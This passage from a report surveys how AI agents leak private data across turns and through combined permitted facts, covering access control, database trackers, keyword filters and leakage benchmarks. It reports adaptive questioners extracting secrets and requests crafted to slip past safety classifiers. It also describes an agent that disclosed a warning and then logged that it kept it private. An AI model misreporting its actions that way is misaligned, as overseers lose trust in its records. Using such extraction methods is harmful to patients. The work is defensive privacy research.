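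Das and colleagues suggest that the later decline could come from the questioner running out of new approaches or the agent becoming more cautious. The easier cases may also have already leaked. The timing of the peak seems to depend on the questioner's strategy. The planning questioner approached its target gradually and did best after several turns, while the one that chose one move at a time did best at the start. In the family history tests, the likelihood of a leak with the 70-billion-parameter questioner stayed substantial beyond turn 20 and began to decline only after about turn 60.

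These results do not support a general rule about which turns are dangerous. Cooperative agents tend to volunteer too much as soon as they start a task, and a scripted agent discloses when the script reaches the right question. A conversation with no leak in its first three turns is less likely to involve a careless agent, but an adaptive questioner could still be working towards the secret.

All of this timing evidence concerns protected values that the agent stated. In a composite leak, by contrast, the recipient becomes confident only after receiving enough fragments. In the billing conversation, a count of stated diagnoses would stay at zero throughout. The early peak in stated secrets therefore does not show when a recipient could infer one.

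### What the agent's own history contributes

Developers decide how much of the earlier conversation an agent receives at each turn, and this choice can affect what the agent discloses. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tested this effect in ten-turn conversations with three older open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. A scripted questioner tried to make the models reveal real email addresses and phone numbers from those emails. In some tests, a retrieval system also added Wikipedia passages to each prompt, none of which contained the contact details.

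With retrieval on, models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many real contact details when they received the full history as when they received only the current message. Keeping just one previous turn brought disclosure back to about the full-history level, so only clearing the history completely reduced it substantially. Without retrieval, full history nearly doubled disclosure in one model, hardly changed it in another and slightly reduced it in the third.

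The size of this effect does not apply to a billing agent, because Khaderi and colleagues looked for facts that the models had memorised in training, whereas a billing agent reads the secret in a file. Even if the hospital cleared the conversation history before each turn, the file would still be in the agent's context.

Clearing the history could make composite leaks harder to prevent, because the agent, like a stateless control, would have no record of what it had already told the checker.

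An audit that sends single messages, or runs with conversation history switched off, may reveal little about a deployed agent that remembers the conversation. Auditors should use the same history settings as the real system and run conversations for a realistic number of turns.

Khaderi and colleagues also checked whether each disclosed item was already in the model's input. In their main experiment, 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks were already there, mostly because the model had repeated an address from the questioner's prompt. They excluded these, which makes sense for measuring what a model has memorised. A privacy audit of a billing agent would need a different rule. If the checker asks whether the patient takes sertraline and the agent says yes, the checker has learned something about the patient even though the question already named the drug. Excluding such answers would hide leaks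 through confirmation, which was by far the most revealing type of turn in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test.

### Leaks without an attacker

In the audit by Das and colleagues, ordinary conversations ended quickly and without a leak. The adaptive questioners usually avoided completing the task until they had the secret, because the agent might otherwise have ended the conversation. A billing agent could therefore hand a routine claim over to a person when the conversation runs much longer than usual. This would interrupt a questioner who needed 10 or 20 turns, but not one who succeeded at once or spread the questions over several conversations.

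Sharma and colleagues found that agents shared details the task did not require even in cooperative conversations with no attacker. Models that shared more of the necessary information also tended to leak more of the rest. Leakage rose by 39% on average when the instructions stressed that the agents must accomplish the task and share all necessary information, even though the same instructions told them not to share anything private.

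The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes studied the same problem in more realistic settings in a joint test published in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three large models 12 routine tasks, such as sending welcome emails to new staff, summarising a meeting and handling a refund. The agents worked with email, calendars and databases that contained sensitive material alongside the information the tasks required, and another language model played the user. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model.

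The test provides direct evidence about explicit leaks without an attacker. It provides much less evidence about incremental leakage, because Baek and colleagues checked whether particular items had reached the wrong person but did not test what a recipient could infer from several permitted items. They also did not report leakage by turn. The "turns" they counted were calls to the agent's model, many of which involved tools and no message to the user.

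None of the three models completed every task both correctly and safely. Between 15% and 58% of runs met all the correctness and safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Whether an agent finished the task was a poor guide to whether it had protected the data. In Singapore's runs of a task about a late delivery, two of the models met all the correctness criteria in every run but never met all the safety criteria. The third model met all the safety criteria in every run.

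Baek and colleagues had instructed the simulated customer in that task to be pushy and to ask for supplier details and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. This behavior falls somewhere between routine use and an attack, and resembles that of a real customer who is annoyed about a missing laptop and keeps asking questions.

In other tasks the agents made mistakes without that kind of pressure. One agent was handling a refund for a customer whose record carried an internal risk warning. It noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the warning. It then included the warning in its message to the customer, and afterwards recorded that it had kept the information private. A hospital that checked only the agent's reasoning or the agent's record of its actions would have concluded that the rule had worked.

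## Role-based access control: permitted facts, forbidden conclusions

Role-based access control (RBAC) can keep a psychiatrist's notes out of a billing agent's context, but its rules don't cover what someone could infer from the facts a role is allowed to see. Database researchers identified this gap in the 1970s, and it has returned with agents that look up records for other people.

### From a request to a decision

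An RBAC system first establishes who is asking, for instance by checking the claims checker's login. It then looks up that person's role and permissions, and compares the permissions with the items the request needs. If the role permits every item, the system allows the request. Otherwise, it denies it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing who sent a request does not establish what that person may have.

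Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, define the comparison exactly for databases. Each user u has a set of permitted tables, T_u, and a set of permitted columns within each of those tables, C_u(t). A query y complies with the policy if

tab(y) ⊆ T_u, and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t in tab(y)

Here tab(y) is the set of tables that query y uses, col(y, t) is the set of columns it uses in table t, and ⊆ means "lies within". The correct decision is to permit a question if some compliant query can answer it, and to deny it otherwise.

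In the billing conversation, the checker's role permits three columns that the questions need and excludes the diagnosis.

| Question | Column needed | Permitted to the role? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What medication does the patient take? | Drug name | Yes | Allow |
| What appointments is the hospital charging for? | Appointment type | Yes | Allow |
| When was the patient away from work? | Dates of absence | Yes | Allow |
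| What is the diagnosis? (never asked) | Diagnosis | No | Deny |

All three decisions are correct under the policy, and the checker ends up 92% sure of the diagnosis.

The checker could ask for the drug, the appointment type and the dates in one message, and the RBAC system would still allow it because each column is permitted. Adding a log of past requests would not change the decision, because the policy has no rule about combinations to check the log against. To stop this leak, the hospital needs both a rule about which facts may be combined and a record of what it has already disclosed.

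### What the agent may read and what the recipient may hear

The billing agent usually has its own account, which may have wider permissions than the checker's. Suppose the agent's account can read diagnoses because the agent also prepares internal reports. When the checker asks a question, the database looks up the agent's role and returns the whole file, including the diagnosis. Then only the agent's instructions keep the diagnosis out of the reply.

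Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem: a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Agents are prone to it because, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, they often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. According to Surapani and colleagues, the service that holds the data can often identify only the owner of the credentials the agent is using, not the person the agent is working for.

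Ordinary faults can also cause the problem. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a company's AI platform that was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the software silently fell back to a general login, and users' requests reached material outside their workspace. The engineers fixed this by making requests fail whenever the session could not be tied to its workspace.

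The hospital can fix this failure by applying the recipient's permissions at retrieval. When the agent works for the checker, the database releases only what the checker's role permits, so the recorded diagnosis never enters the agent's context and the agent cannot pass it on.

This repair has to cover every way information can enter the agent's context. Lahjouji and Colaco note that files, unlike databases, usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. A referral letter stored with the invoices could put the diagnosis back into the context. The agent's long-term memory could do the same if it contains notes from an earlier session with a psychiatrist.

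Some tasks also require a fact that the recipient is not allowed to have. For example, to confirm that a treatment is justified, someone must compare it with the diagnosis. A separate program could make the comparison and give the agent only a yes or no, although that answer would be another fragment.

Enforcing the checker's permissions perfectly at retrieval would not stop the composite leak. The agent would still retrieve the drug name, the appointment type and the dates of absence, which are enough for the checker to infer the diagnosis. The agent might also make the inference itself and mention "the patient's depression" in a summary without having read the diagnosis. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data to infer a relationship that no single source discloses.

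### When the model applies the role rules

An organisation might give the agent the whole file, describe the recipient's role in the instructions, and rely on the model to apply the rules. Klisura and colleagues tested how well models do this. They took two large collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each database, with access ranging from the whole database to a few harmless tables. A simple program computed the correct decision for each of about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

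They then gave four models the database's structure, the role's permissions and the question. In the one-step version, a model either wrote a database query or refused. In the two-step version, one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and a second model checked the query against the permissions.

The main score was F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the one-step versions scored between 0.55 and 0.83, and the two-step versions between 0.82 and 0.88. For GPT-4o-mini on Spider, the one-step version let through 29% of forbidden requests and the two-step version 14%. On BIRD, the two-step version let through about 5%, but nearly a quarter of its refusals were wrong.

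Longer policies made every approach less reliable. The two-step GPT-4o-mini system's score fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones. Training a small model on role rules raised its score to 0.93 on new questions from Spider, but it scored only 0.66 on BIRD. A model trained on one hospital department's records could therefore apply the rules much less well in another.

These models are small and well behind current ones, so their error rates are probably higher than a present-day agent's. But the program that supplied the correct answers made no such errors, because it only had to compare lists of columns. When a rule concerns columns, the database should enforce it, and there is little reason to use a model of any size. Models could be more useful for free text, which has no columns to check, but these scores come from database questions, each asked on its own.

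### Inference in databases

The 1979 survey *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, treats access controls and inference controls as separate safeguards. Access controls regulate which data a user may read or write. Inference controls are meant to stop a user from deducing confidential facts through a carefully designed series of questions.

The inference problem is that someone can work out a protected fact from permitted ones. The closely related aggregation problem is that a collection of items can deserve more protection than any item in it. Both problems arose in databases that published statistics about groups while keeping individual records secret. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that harmless-looking statistics still contain small traces of the records behind them, and that someone who correlates enough statistics can recover an individual's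 data.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why the natural precaution of refusing questions about very small groups fails. Its example is a database of 12 university employees that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the total for a group of 11 from the total for all 12 to isolate one person's data.

The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. A direct question would concern one person, so the database would refuse it. The questioner asks about two larger groups instead:

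- The five women earn $90,000 in total.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total.

The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Both questions satisfy the size rule, and neither answer on its own discloses anyone's salary. The second group is the "tracker", a permitted group that lets the questioner isolate a forbidden one.

This tracker relies on knowing something about Dodd, so a new target would need a new tracker. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, a single group that works for any target. The seven men in the example are one such group. The questioner first adds the men's salaries ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000) to get the total for everyone, $194,000. The men together with Dodd earn $119,000, and the women together with Dodd, who is already one of them, earn $90,000. These two answers count Dodd twice and everyone else once,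 so subtracting $194,000 leaves her salary of $15,000.

A general tracker can exist even when the smallest permitted group is a quarter of the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that almost all databases have one, and that very strict limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect its records.

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979), in the same journal issue, explained why access control was the wrong tool for this problem. Even the more advanced mechanisms of the time, which tracked where information had come from, did not interpret the database's content and had "no notion of a history of information already given out". The billing agent's RBAC system also does not represent the fact that sertraline is evidence of depression, and its decisions do not depend on what the checker already has.

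### Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall

Ten years later, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* set out an access rule that does depend on history. They modelled it on the rules for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor.

The system groups each company's files into a dataset and puts competitors' datasets into the same "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any dataset. After opening Oil Company A's, the analyst may no longer open Oil Company B's, but may still open a bank's, because banks are in a different class. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B's, the system would have blocked Oil Company A's instead. The system enforces this by keeping a table of who has opened what.

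Fixed permissions cannot fully reproduce the rule. For nine companies in three classes of three, administrators could list the 27 permitted combinations and assign one to each analyst, but analysts could then no longer choose freely. If an analyst fell ill, managers also could not safely give the files to a colleague without knowing which competing files the colleague had already opened, and a list of permissions does not record this.

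A hospital could apply the same idea to facts about one patient by putting the drug name, the appointment type and the dates of absence into one conflict class. A checker who had received one of these facts could not receive the others. In the running example, this would keep the probability of depression at 50% or less.

The rule would also block more than necessary. With the figures used earlier, the drug and the therapy together give a probability of 80%, the drug and the sick leave 75%, and the therapy and the sick leave 57%. Only the last pair is acceptable under a limit of 60%. But because the drug conflicts with both other facts, all three must go in the same class, and the rule then forbids the acceptable pair too. Such classes also can't express a policy that allows any two of the facts but not all three.

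Brewer and Nash did not try to solve the inference problem. In their model, a user possesses only the information obtained from the system, so anything learned elsewhere does not count. They also let analysts compare companies using disguised data, and assumed that nobody could work out which company the data came from.

Two of their design choices are still useful for agents. They attach the history to a person rather than a program, because an analyst could otherwise open competing files through two programs. A billing agent that kept a separate record for each conversation would have the same weakness, since the checker could start a new conversation. They also restrict writing, because if an analyst copied Oil Company A's figures into a bank's files, a colleague who worked for Oil Company B could read them there. An agent that saves notes to a shared memory can pass facts between recipients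 in the same way.

### What carries over to agents

The principle behind the tracker, that individually permitted answers can together reveal forbidden information, applies directly to agents. Surapani and colleagues caution that the old countermeasures do not transfer as easily. Neither minimum group sizes nor added noise helps a billing agent, because it has to answer questions about a single patient.

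Leaks are also harder to recognise in an agent's answers. A tracker recovers an exact salary by subtraction, and an auditor can prove that two particular questions reveal it. The checker only becomes more confident of a diagnosis, and how confident depends on medical knowledge that isn't in the hospital's database. The agent may also draw on a changing set of tools and documents. Tallam argues that this makes it hard to specify in advance what an agent will combine, and considers the problem unsolved in the general case.

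Agents can often identify who they are dealing with. A hospital that deals with a few named insurers can keep a history for each much more easily than a public statistics service can for anonymous users.

### Secrets divided among several agents

In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, each agent held only part of the data needed to infer a secret. Each knew what kind of table the others held, but not the entries. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match the numbers to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who combines their answers learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, apparently to check himself for heart trouble.

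The study used 119 scenarios, some with sensitive conclusions and some with harmless ones that required combining answers in the same way. A questioner running on Qwen3-32B asked the agents one question at a time, and a language model judged whether the questioner had reached the right conclusion. In the basic condition, the agents reasoned step by step about each question using only their own data. They had no list of sensitive combinations and no record of earlier questions.

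| Model behind the agents | Sensitive conclusions blocked | Harmless conclusions reached | Both outcomes correct in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |

The paper's abstract reports about 39% for ordinary reasoning, but the results table shows that figure comes from Gemini agents that also had the list and the record.

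Qwen3-32B and Gemini probably did not protect anything on purpose. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner failed to reach 31.1% of the sensitive conclusions and 31.1% of the harmless ones. With Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. We would expect this from agents that could not tell the two apart and sometimes failed to give a usable answer. GPT-5 did distinguish between them, blocking about twice as many sensitive conclusions as harmless ones, but the questioner still reached nearly 30% of the sensitive ones.

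The researchers gave the questioner a fixed plan that set out whose records to consult and what to look for. A real questioner would first have to discover which facts combine into a secret and who holds them, and would sometimes fail. The researchers supplied the plan to measure how much the agents would leak to someone who already knew this. The leakage rates are therefore upper estimates as far as planning is concerned.

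They are not upper limits in every respect, because a more capable questioner might carry out the same plan better or find another route after a refusal. Some plans are also easy to find. A claims checker can see without help that a prescription and a type of appointment bear on a diagnosis, so having a plan would give little advantage in the billing conversation.

Stricter access control at each agent would not have changed the results much, because every table contained only entries that were harmless on their own. A company could limit each department's agent to that department's data and still be exposed to an employee who is allowed to question all the agents.

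### Permitted steps within a single request

Agents can also combine facts within a single task, without a conversation. Many companies use a model called an orchestrator to divide a request into steps for other agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), tested whether each step could pass inspection while the whole plan broke company policy. They simulated 14 business scenarios in finance, information security and human resources. In each, the user's only action was to send one ordinary-sounding request.

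In one scenario, the user wanted board members to see live customer figures on their own devices. The orchestrator planned to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step was routine, but together they would have sent personal data outside the company without the agreement that its policy required. The researchers counted 10 of 14 requests (71%) that produced a plan violating policy even though every step had passed the safety classifiers that could block it.

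The 71% is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers had a model write several versions of each request and chose the one most likely to get past the filters. It does not measure incremental leakage either, since there was only one request and nobody gathered answers over time. The checks on each step were general safety classifiers rather than role rules, and they look for things like toxic or dangerous content.

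Only three scenarios involved combining personnel data that a user might be allowed to see field by field. One of these, a report joining each employee's salary, performance and disciplinary record, counted as a success. Another is included in the total of ten, although the problem was visible in a single step. The third did not meet the criteria for a violation. Most of the scenarios concerned other violations, such as sending data to outside services or making changes without approval, yet Tallam cites the 71% as direct evidence that combining authorised data is a practical danger.

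When Ahad and colleagues asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans, so a better check on each step might have stopped some of them. The researchers' own check, which read the whole plan before any step ran, flagged all ten violations, but that was guaranteed because a plan counted as a violation only if this check had flagged it. Its lack of false alarms on eight legitimate plans is more informative.

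### Drawing roles more narrowly

A defender of RBAC could reply that the hospital's role is badly designed, and that the checker should not have access to all three facts if combining them is dangerous. This is the principle of data minimisation, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Some database systems enforce it by attaching a purpose to each piece of data and checking the purpose at every access.

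Minimisation reduces composite leaks. If the hospital removed the drug name from the checker's role, the probability of depression given the therapy and the sick leave would be 57%. Minimisation also limits the damage from careless replies, software faults and attacks. There is hardly any reason to give a role access to facts that no legitimate task requires.

The choice of fact matters, though, because removing the appointment type instead would still leave the probability at 75%, and removing only the dates of absence would leave it at 80%. The most revealing fact is often the one that someone needs. For example, a checker cannot settle a pharmacy claim without the drug name.

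The hospital could create separate roles for pharmacy, therapy and lost earnings, each with access to one fact. But the insurer would then need at least three people for a claim that one person could have handled. As with separate claim types, the split would also fail if those people shared notes, which the hospital can't control.

Very narrow permissions have drawbacks, particularly for agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable largely because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. If an agent instead requests each permission as it needs it, people must approve more requests, and they may start approving them mechanically or grant lasting access to avoid the interruptions. The researchers recommend judging a system of narrow permissions by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

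More detailed rules do not solve the problem either if they still judge each access separately. Attribute-based access control, for example, can base decisions on the time, the purpose and the sensitivity of the data, but Tallam points out that it treats every decision as independent, so it cannot limit what a series of permitted accesses reveals.

The hospital could instead write rules that forbid particular combinations of fields, but there are too many to review one by one. A patient record with 20 fields has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and over a million combinations of two or more. The danger also depends on the values in those fields. An antibiotic reveals nothing about a patient's mental health, sertraline is moderate evidence of depression, and lithium is strong evidence of a mood disorder on its own. A rule about the "drug name" column treats them all alike. The hospital would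 also have to update its rules whenever the agent gained access to a new tool or data source.

Starting from the secrets is more practical. A hospital may have only a few kinds of protected attribute, and its clinicians could name the facts that most strongly suggest each one. Their list would catch the obvious combinations, such as an antidepressant with psychotherapy, and miss the unusual ones. Even a correct list is of limited use without a record of what the recipient already has. When Patil and colleagues told their agents which combinations were sensitive but gave them no history of earlier questions, the share of secrets protected rose by only about five percentage points for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, and not at all for Gemini.

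## Keyword filters: secrets that contain no forbidden word

Role-based access control limits which records the agent may use for a recipient, while a keyword filter checks the text the agent writes. The filter can block a card number or a stated diagnosis even if the access rules failed to keep it out of the agent's context. But it can only remove what it is set to detect, and none of the three answers in the billing conversation contains a diagnosis.

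### How a static filter works

The simplest filter searches every reply for terms the hospital has listed, such as "depression" and "bipolar disorder". A regular expression describes a pattern, such as the three, two and four digits of a US Social Security number. A named-entity recogniser is a small trained model that uses the surrounding words to identify people, organisations and places. Some filters also use a language model to check whether a passage reveals a protected fact. When the filter finds a match, it either blocks the whole message or replaces the match with a placeholder.

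*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters that remove personal details from text before it reaches a language model, using 100 invented CVs containing 900 such details. All four filters had patterns for addresses and dates of birth, and a rule that removed the CV owner's name. They replaced each distinct value with its own numbered placeholder, so a reader could still tell two people apart.

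The filter that relied on patterns and the known name found 88.9% of the details. It missed only the names of the 100 referees, which follow no pattern and were not known to the system in advance. The other three filters added a name recogniser and found every detail. Two of these used Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft that combines patterns with name recognition, though one used it only to find names.

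The pattern-based filter typically took 0.2 milliseconds per CV and the slowest filter took 38 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for a call to a language model. The delay is therefore hardly a reason to go without a filter. The perfect scores are less informative, because the CVs all had the same layout and used only a handful of names. The researchers also had to correct the recogniser by hand after it mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

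The filters were designed to leave each applicant's city and state in the text, on the grounds that these do not identify anyone on their own. They also kept the applicant's employer and skills. In a small town, those details together could well identify someone, but the test would not have counted that as a leak.

### Secrets with a fixed format

Filters work best on secrets with a fixed format. In *Hardening x402* (2026), which tested filters on payment data, regular expressions found nearly all email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and Social Security numbers with no false alarms, but they found no personal names. Detectors based on language models can also miss names. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Presidio found every Social Security number and IP address in two test sets, while one such detector missed 22.3% of people's names in the less familiar set.

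Credentials such as API keys, which programs use to log in to a service, often have a recognisable format too, but someone has to write a pattern for it. The detector in *SurrogateShield* (2026) had a pattern for API keys and found 32 of them in its test data, whereas Presidio had no category for them.

A filter can also miss data that it has a pattern for. In *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several collections of test data, Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers despite having a recogniser for them, possibly because the recogniser also verifies the check digit, which is often wrong in invented numbers. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector caught only 19.6% of local phone numbers before they added a pattern for that format, and 99.3% afterwards. A hospital should therefore test a filter on its own policy and patient numbers before relying on it.

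Patterns can also be too broad. In the *SurrogateShield* test, Presidio treated every date as a possible date of birth, so only about half of its matches were right. In the billing conversation, such a rule would mask the dates of absence, which the claims checker needs to calculate lost earnings.

### The billing conversation through a filter

Suppose the hospital gives its filter a complete list of mental health diagnoses, with their synonyms and billing codes. The agent's three replies contain "sertraline", "weekly psychotherapy" and some dates. Nothing matches the list, so the filter passes all three, and the checker ends up 92% sure of the diagnosis.

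The hospital could add drug names to the list. The first reply would then state that the patient takes "[MEDICATION_1]". The checker could not confirm that the insurance covers the drug, so the pharmacy claim would stop. Masking the drug would reduce the leak, since the therapy and the sick leave alone give a probability of 57%. But an ordinary filter ignores who will read the reply, so it would also hide the drug from the patient's family doctor, who should know about it.

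A shorter list containing only psychiatric drugs would let claims for antibiotics through, but a checker who saw a masked drug name would then know that the drug was psychiatric. The filter would have to mask every drug name to avoid revealing this.

### Three ways to miss a secret

A keyword filter can miss a secret because the agent reworded it or split it across several messages, or because the recipient inferred it from other facts. A better detector helps a great deal with rewording, only partly with splitting, and hardly at all with inference.

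An agent might paraphrase a diagnosis, telling the checker that the patient "has felt very low since spring and is getting help for it". That discloses the diagnosis fairly clearly without using a listed term. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, measured how often detectors miss such wording. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, a search for planted marker strings and for formats such as card numbers and diagnosis codes found 18% of the leaks. In one typical miss, an agent wrote that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. A small language model acting as judge found 92.6% of the leaks and wrongly flagged roughly one harmless piece in twenty.

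The size of the gap depends on the share of leaks in a test that are rewordings, which was about four-fifths here. Even so, a hospital that protects diagnoses should expect word lists and patterns to miss many explicit leaks that a language model would catch.

Even a better detector needs a rule for how vague a statement must be to be safe. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact leaks from paraphrases and from approximate leaks, which give a rounded or softened version of the fact. When Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model rewrite "pending harassment lawsuit" as "pending legal matter", their detector still counted the result as a disclosure. The hospital would similarly have to decide whether "a long-term condition" and "a psychiatric condition" count as disclosures.

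A keyword filter can miss a value split over several messages. If an agent gives part of a policy number in one reply and the rest in another, neither reply matches the pattern for a whole number. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 records in 25 languages. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, while two large language models found 78% and 84%. Presidio did poorly on the test in general, finding only 23% of complete mentions.

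A better detector can detect part of a number in a reply, but that reply alone doesn't show whether earlier replies disclosed the rest. Blocking every partial number would also disrupt ordinary work, since businesses often quote the last four digits of a card to confirm which one they mean. The solution is to search all the replies together, which requires a record of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues scored their test conversations this way, checking each turn for full and partial disclosures and then the whole transcript.

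**Inference from related facts.** Even a perfect detector of stated diagnoses, searching the whole transcript, would find nothing in the billing conversation.

A detector could instead estimate what each reply implies. This would catch a mention of a drug as revealing as lithium, but with sertraline the detector would have to either leak or refuse, like any other stateless control.

Srivastav and colleagues point out that language models draw conclusions that may not appear word for word in any of their sources. A filter that looks only for wording copied from the patient's file could miss such a conclusion, even when the agent states it outright.

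### What redaction removes and what it preserves

After a filter finds a protected value, it must either remove it or let it through. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared several ways of making this choice in 405 of their scenarios. Protected values occurred 34,884 times in the agents' replies, messages, tool calls, memory and logs. In 34,581 of those cases the value should not have been disclosed, and in the other 303 the recipient was entitled to it.

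One filter masked the types of data that Presidio recognises. "Blanket redaction" masked everything found by the researchers' own detector, which combined patterns, name recognition and a language model. The recipient-aware filter used the same detector, then checked whether the recipient was allowed to have each value. If not, it encrypted the value, replaced it with a pseudonym, reworded it or removed it, depending on the type.

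| Filter | Forbidden disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Recipient-aware filter | 29.25% | 94.1% |

(With no filter, the paper lists 0% of authorised disclosures as preserved, which is hard to interpret because nothing removed them.)

Blanket redaction and the recipient-aware filter let through almost the same share of forbidden disclosures because they missed the same kinds of disclosure. Of the 10,116 forbidden disclosures that got past the recipient-aware filter, 95.5% were values the detector had never flagged. In most of the others, the system could not identify a recipient and fell back on a general rule for that type of data.

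The results also varied with the kind of secret. The recipient-aware filter let through 17.6% of forbidden disclosures for names and addresses and 23.3% for values with a fixed format. For values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, it let through 55.7%. A hospital that mainly wants to protect diagnoses should therefore expect more than the overall 29% to get through.

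The difference between 94.1% and 20.5% is based on only 303 authorised disclosures from ten scenarios. Most of it seems to come from simply having a list of permitted fields. When the researchers replaced the check on the recipient with a fixed list for everyone, the filter preserved all of the authorised disclosures, and the share of forbidden ones remaining rose only slightly, to 29.81%. Ten scenarios are not enough to determine how much checking the recipient helps.

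The comparison counts only protected values that the agents stated, not those that could be inferred. The researchers searched for inferred values in a separate test and confirmed none. In the billing conversation, the recipient-aware filter would let all three permitted answers through and get a perfect score, because it would preserve every authorised disclosure and leave no forbidden one. Blanket redaction would score worse if it masked the drug name, even though the checker would then learn less about the diagnosis.

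### What a check on the final reply misses

Many systems divide a task between several agents, which exchange messages and share a memory. A filter on the final reply does not check either the messages or the memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work, first with a single agent and then with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, only three of which the task required. They used five models that are now well behind current ones and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

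With two agents, the final reply leaked protected data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But the messages between the two agents leaked it in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory in 46.7%. In 2,076 runs (41.7%), data leaked internally but the final reply was clean. That percentage is a share of all runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of violations missed. A check on the final reply would have missed about 60% of the runs that had a leak.

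In a smaller test without attackers, a filter on the final reply reduced the leakage rate there from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. The 1% is surprisingly low, given that pattern matching found only 18% of leaks in the detection test. The filter probably knew each scenario's protected values, as the researchers' later prototype did. A hospital could similarly search each reply for the exact contents of the patient's file, which would catch copied values but not reworded ones.

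The prototype also masked protected values in messages between agents and in memory. In 120 scenarios, this reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents legitimately needed to share the data.

Many of these internal leaks never reached an outsider. The benchmark counts any private field that one agent passes to another when the task doesn't require it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as a breach of data minimisation that makes later disclosure more likely, but they don't claim that every case breaches confidentiality. Data sent to outside tools is a more direct concern. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, the agents passed protected data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

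### Private facts in a research agent's searches

A web search engine is one such tool, and whoever runs it can see every query an agent sends. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies how much someone can work out about a company's private documents from these queries alone.

The paper introduces 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which the agent needs one answer to tackle the next. Most chains combine questions about a fictional company's documents with questions about public web pages, which can lead the agent to put private facts into its searches. In the paper's example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market. It then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a search for something else. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15%, although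 none of the queries contains that claim.

A language model playing the observer received the full list of queries. It tried to infer what the agent was researching, answer specific questions about the private documents, and make true statements about the company without being given questions. The main leakage rate is the share of tasks in which at least one of its answers or statements fully or partly matched a private fact.

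On the 344 test tasks, this rate ranged from 9.7% to 42.9% across six models. Instructing the models not to reveal local information in searches reduced the lowest rate from 9.7% to 1.9%, but another model stayed at about 40%.

Training had a larger effect. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only to solve more tasks, its leakage rate rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. They then penalised each batch of queries both for what it gave away by itself and for what it added to earlier batches. Leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model solved 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7% before any training. When they penalised each batch only for what it gave away by itself, leakage was 15.1%.

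Gurung and colleagues also tried two filters on the untrained model's queries. One removed the company's name and any named entity the agent had already seen in the private documents. The other removed every named entity, including dates and percentages.

| Filter on outgoing searches | Tasks with a leak | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Company name and entities from private documents | 11.6% | 48.8% |
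| Every named entity | 3.8% | 42.5% |

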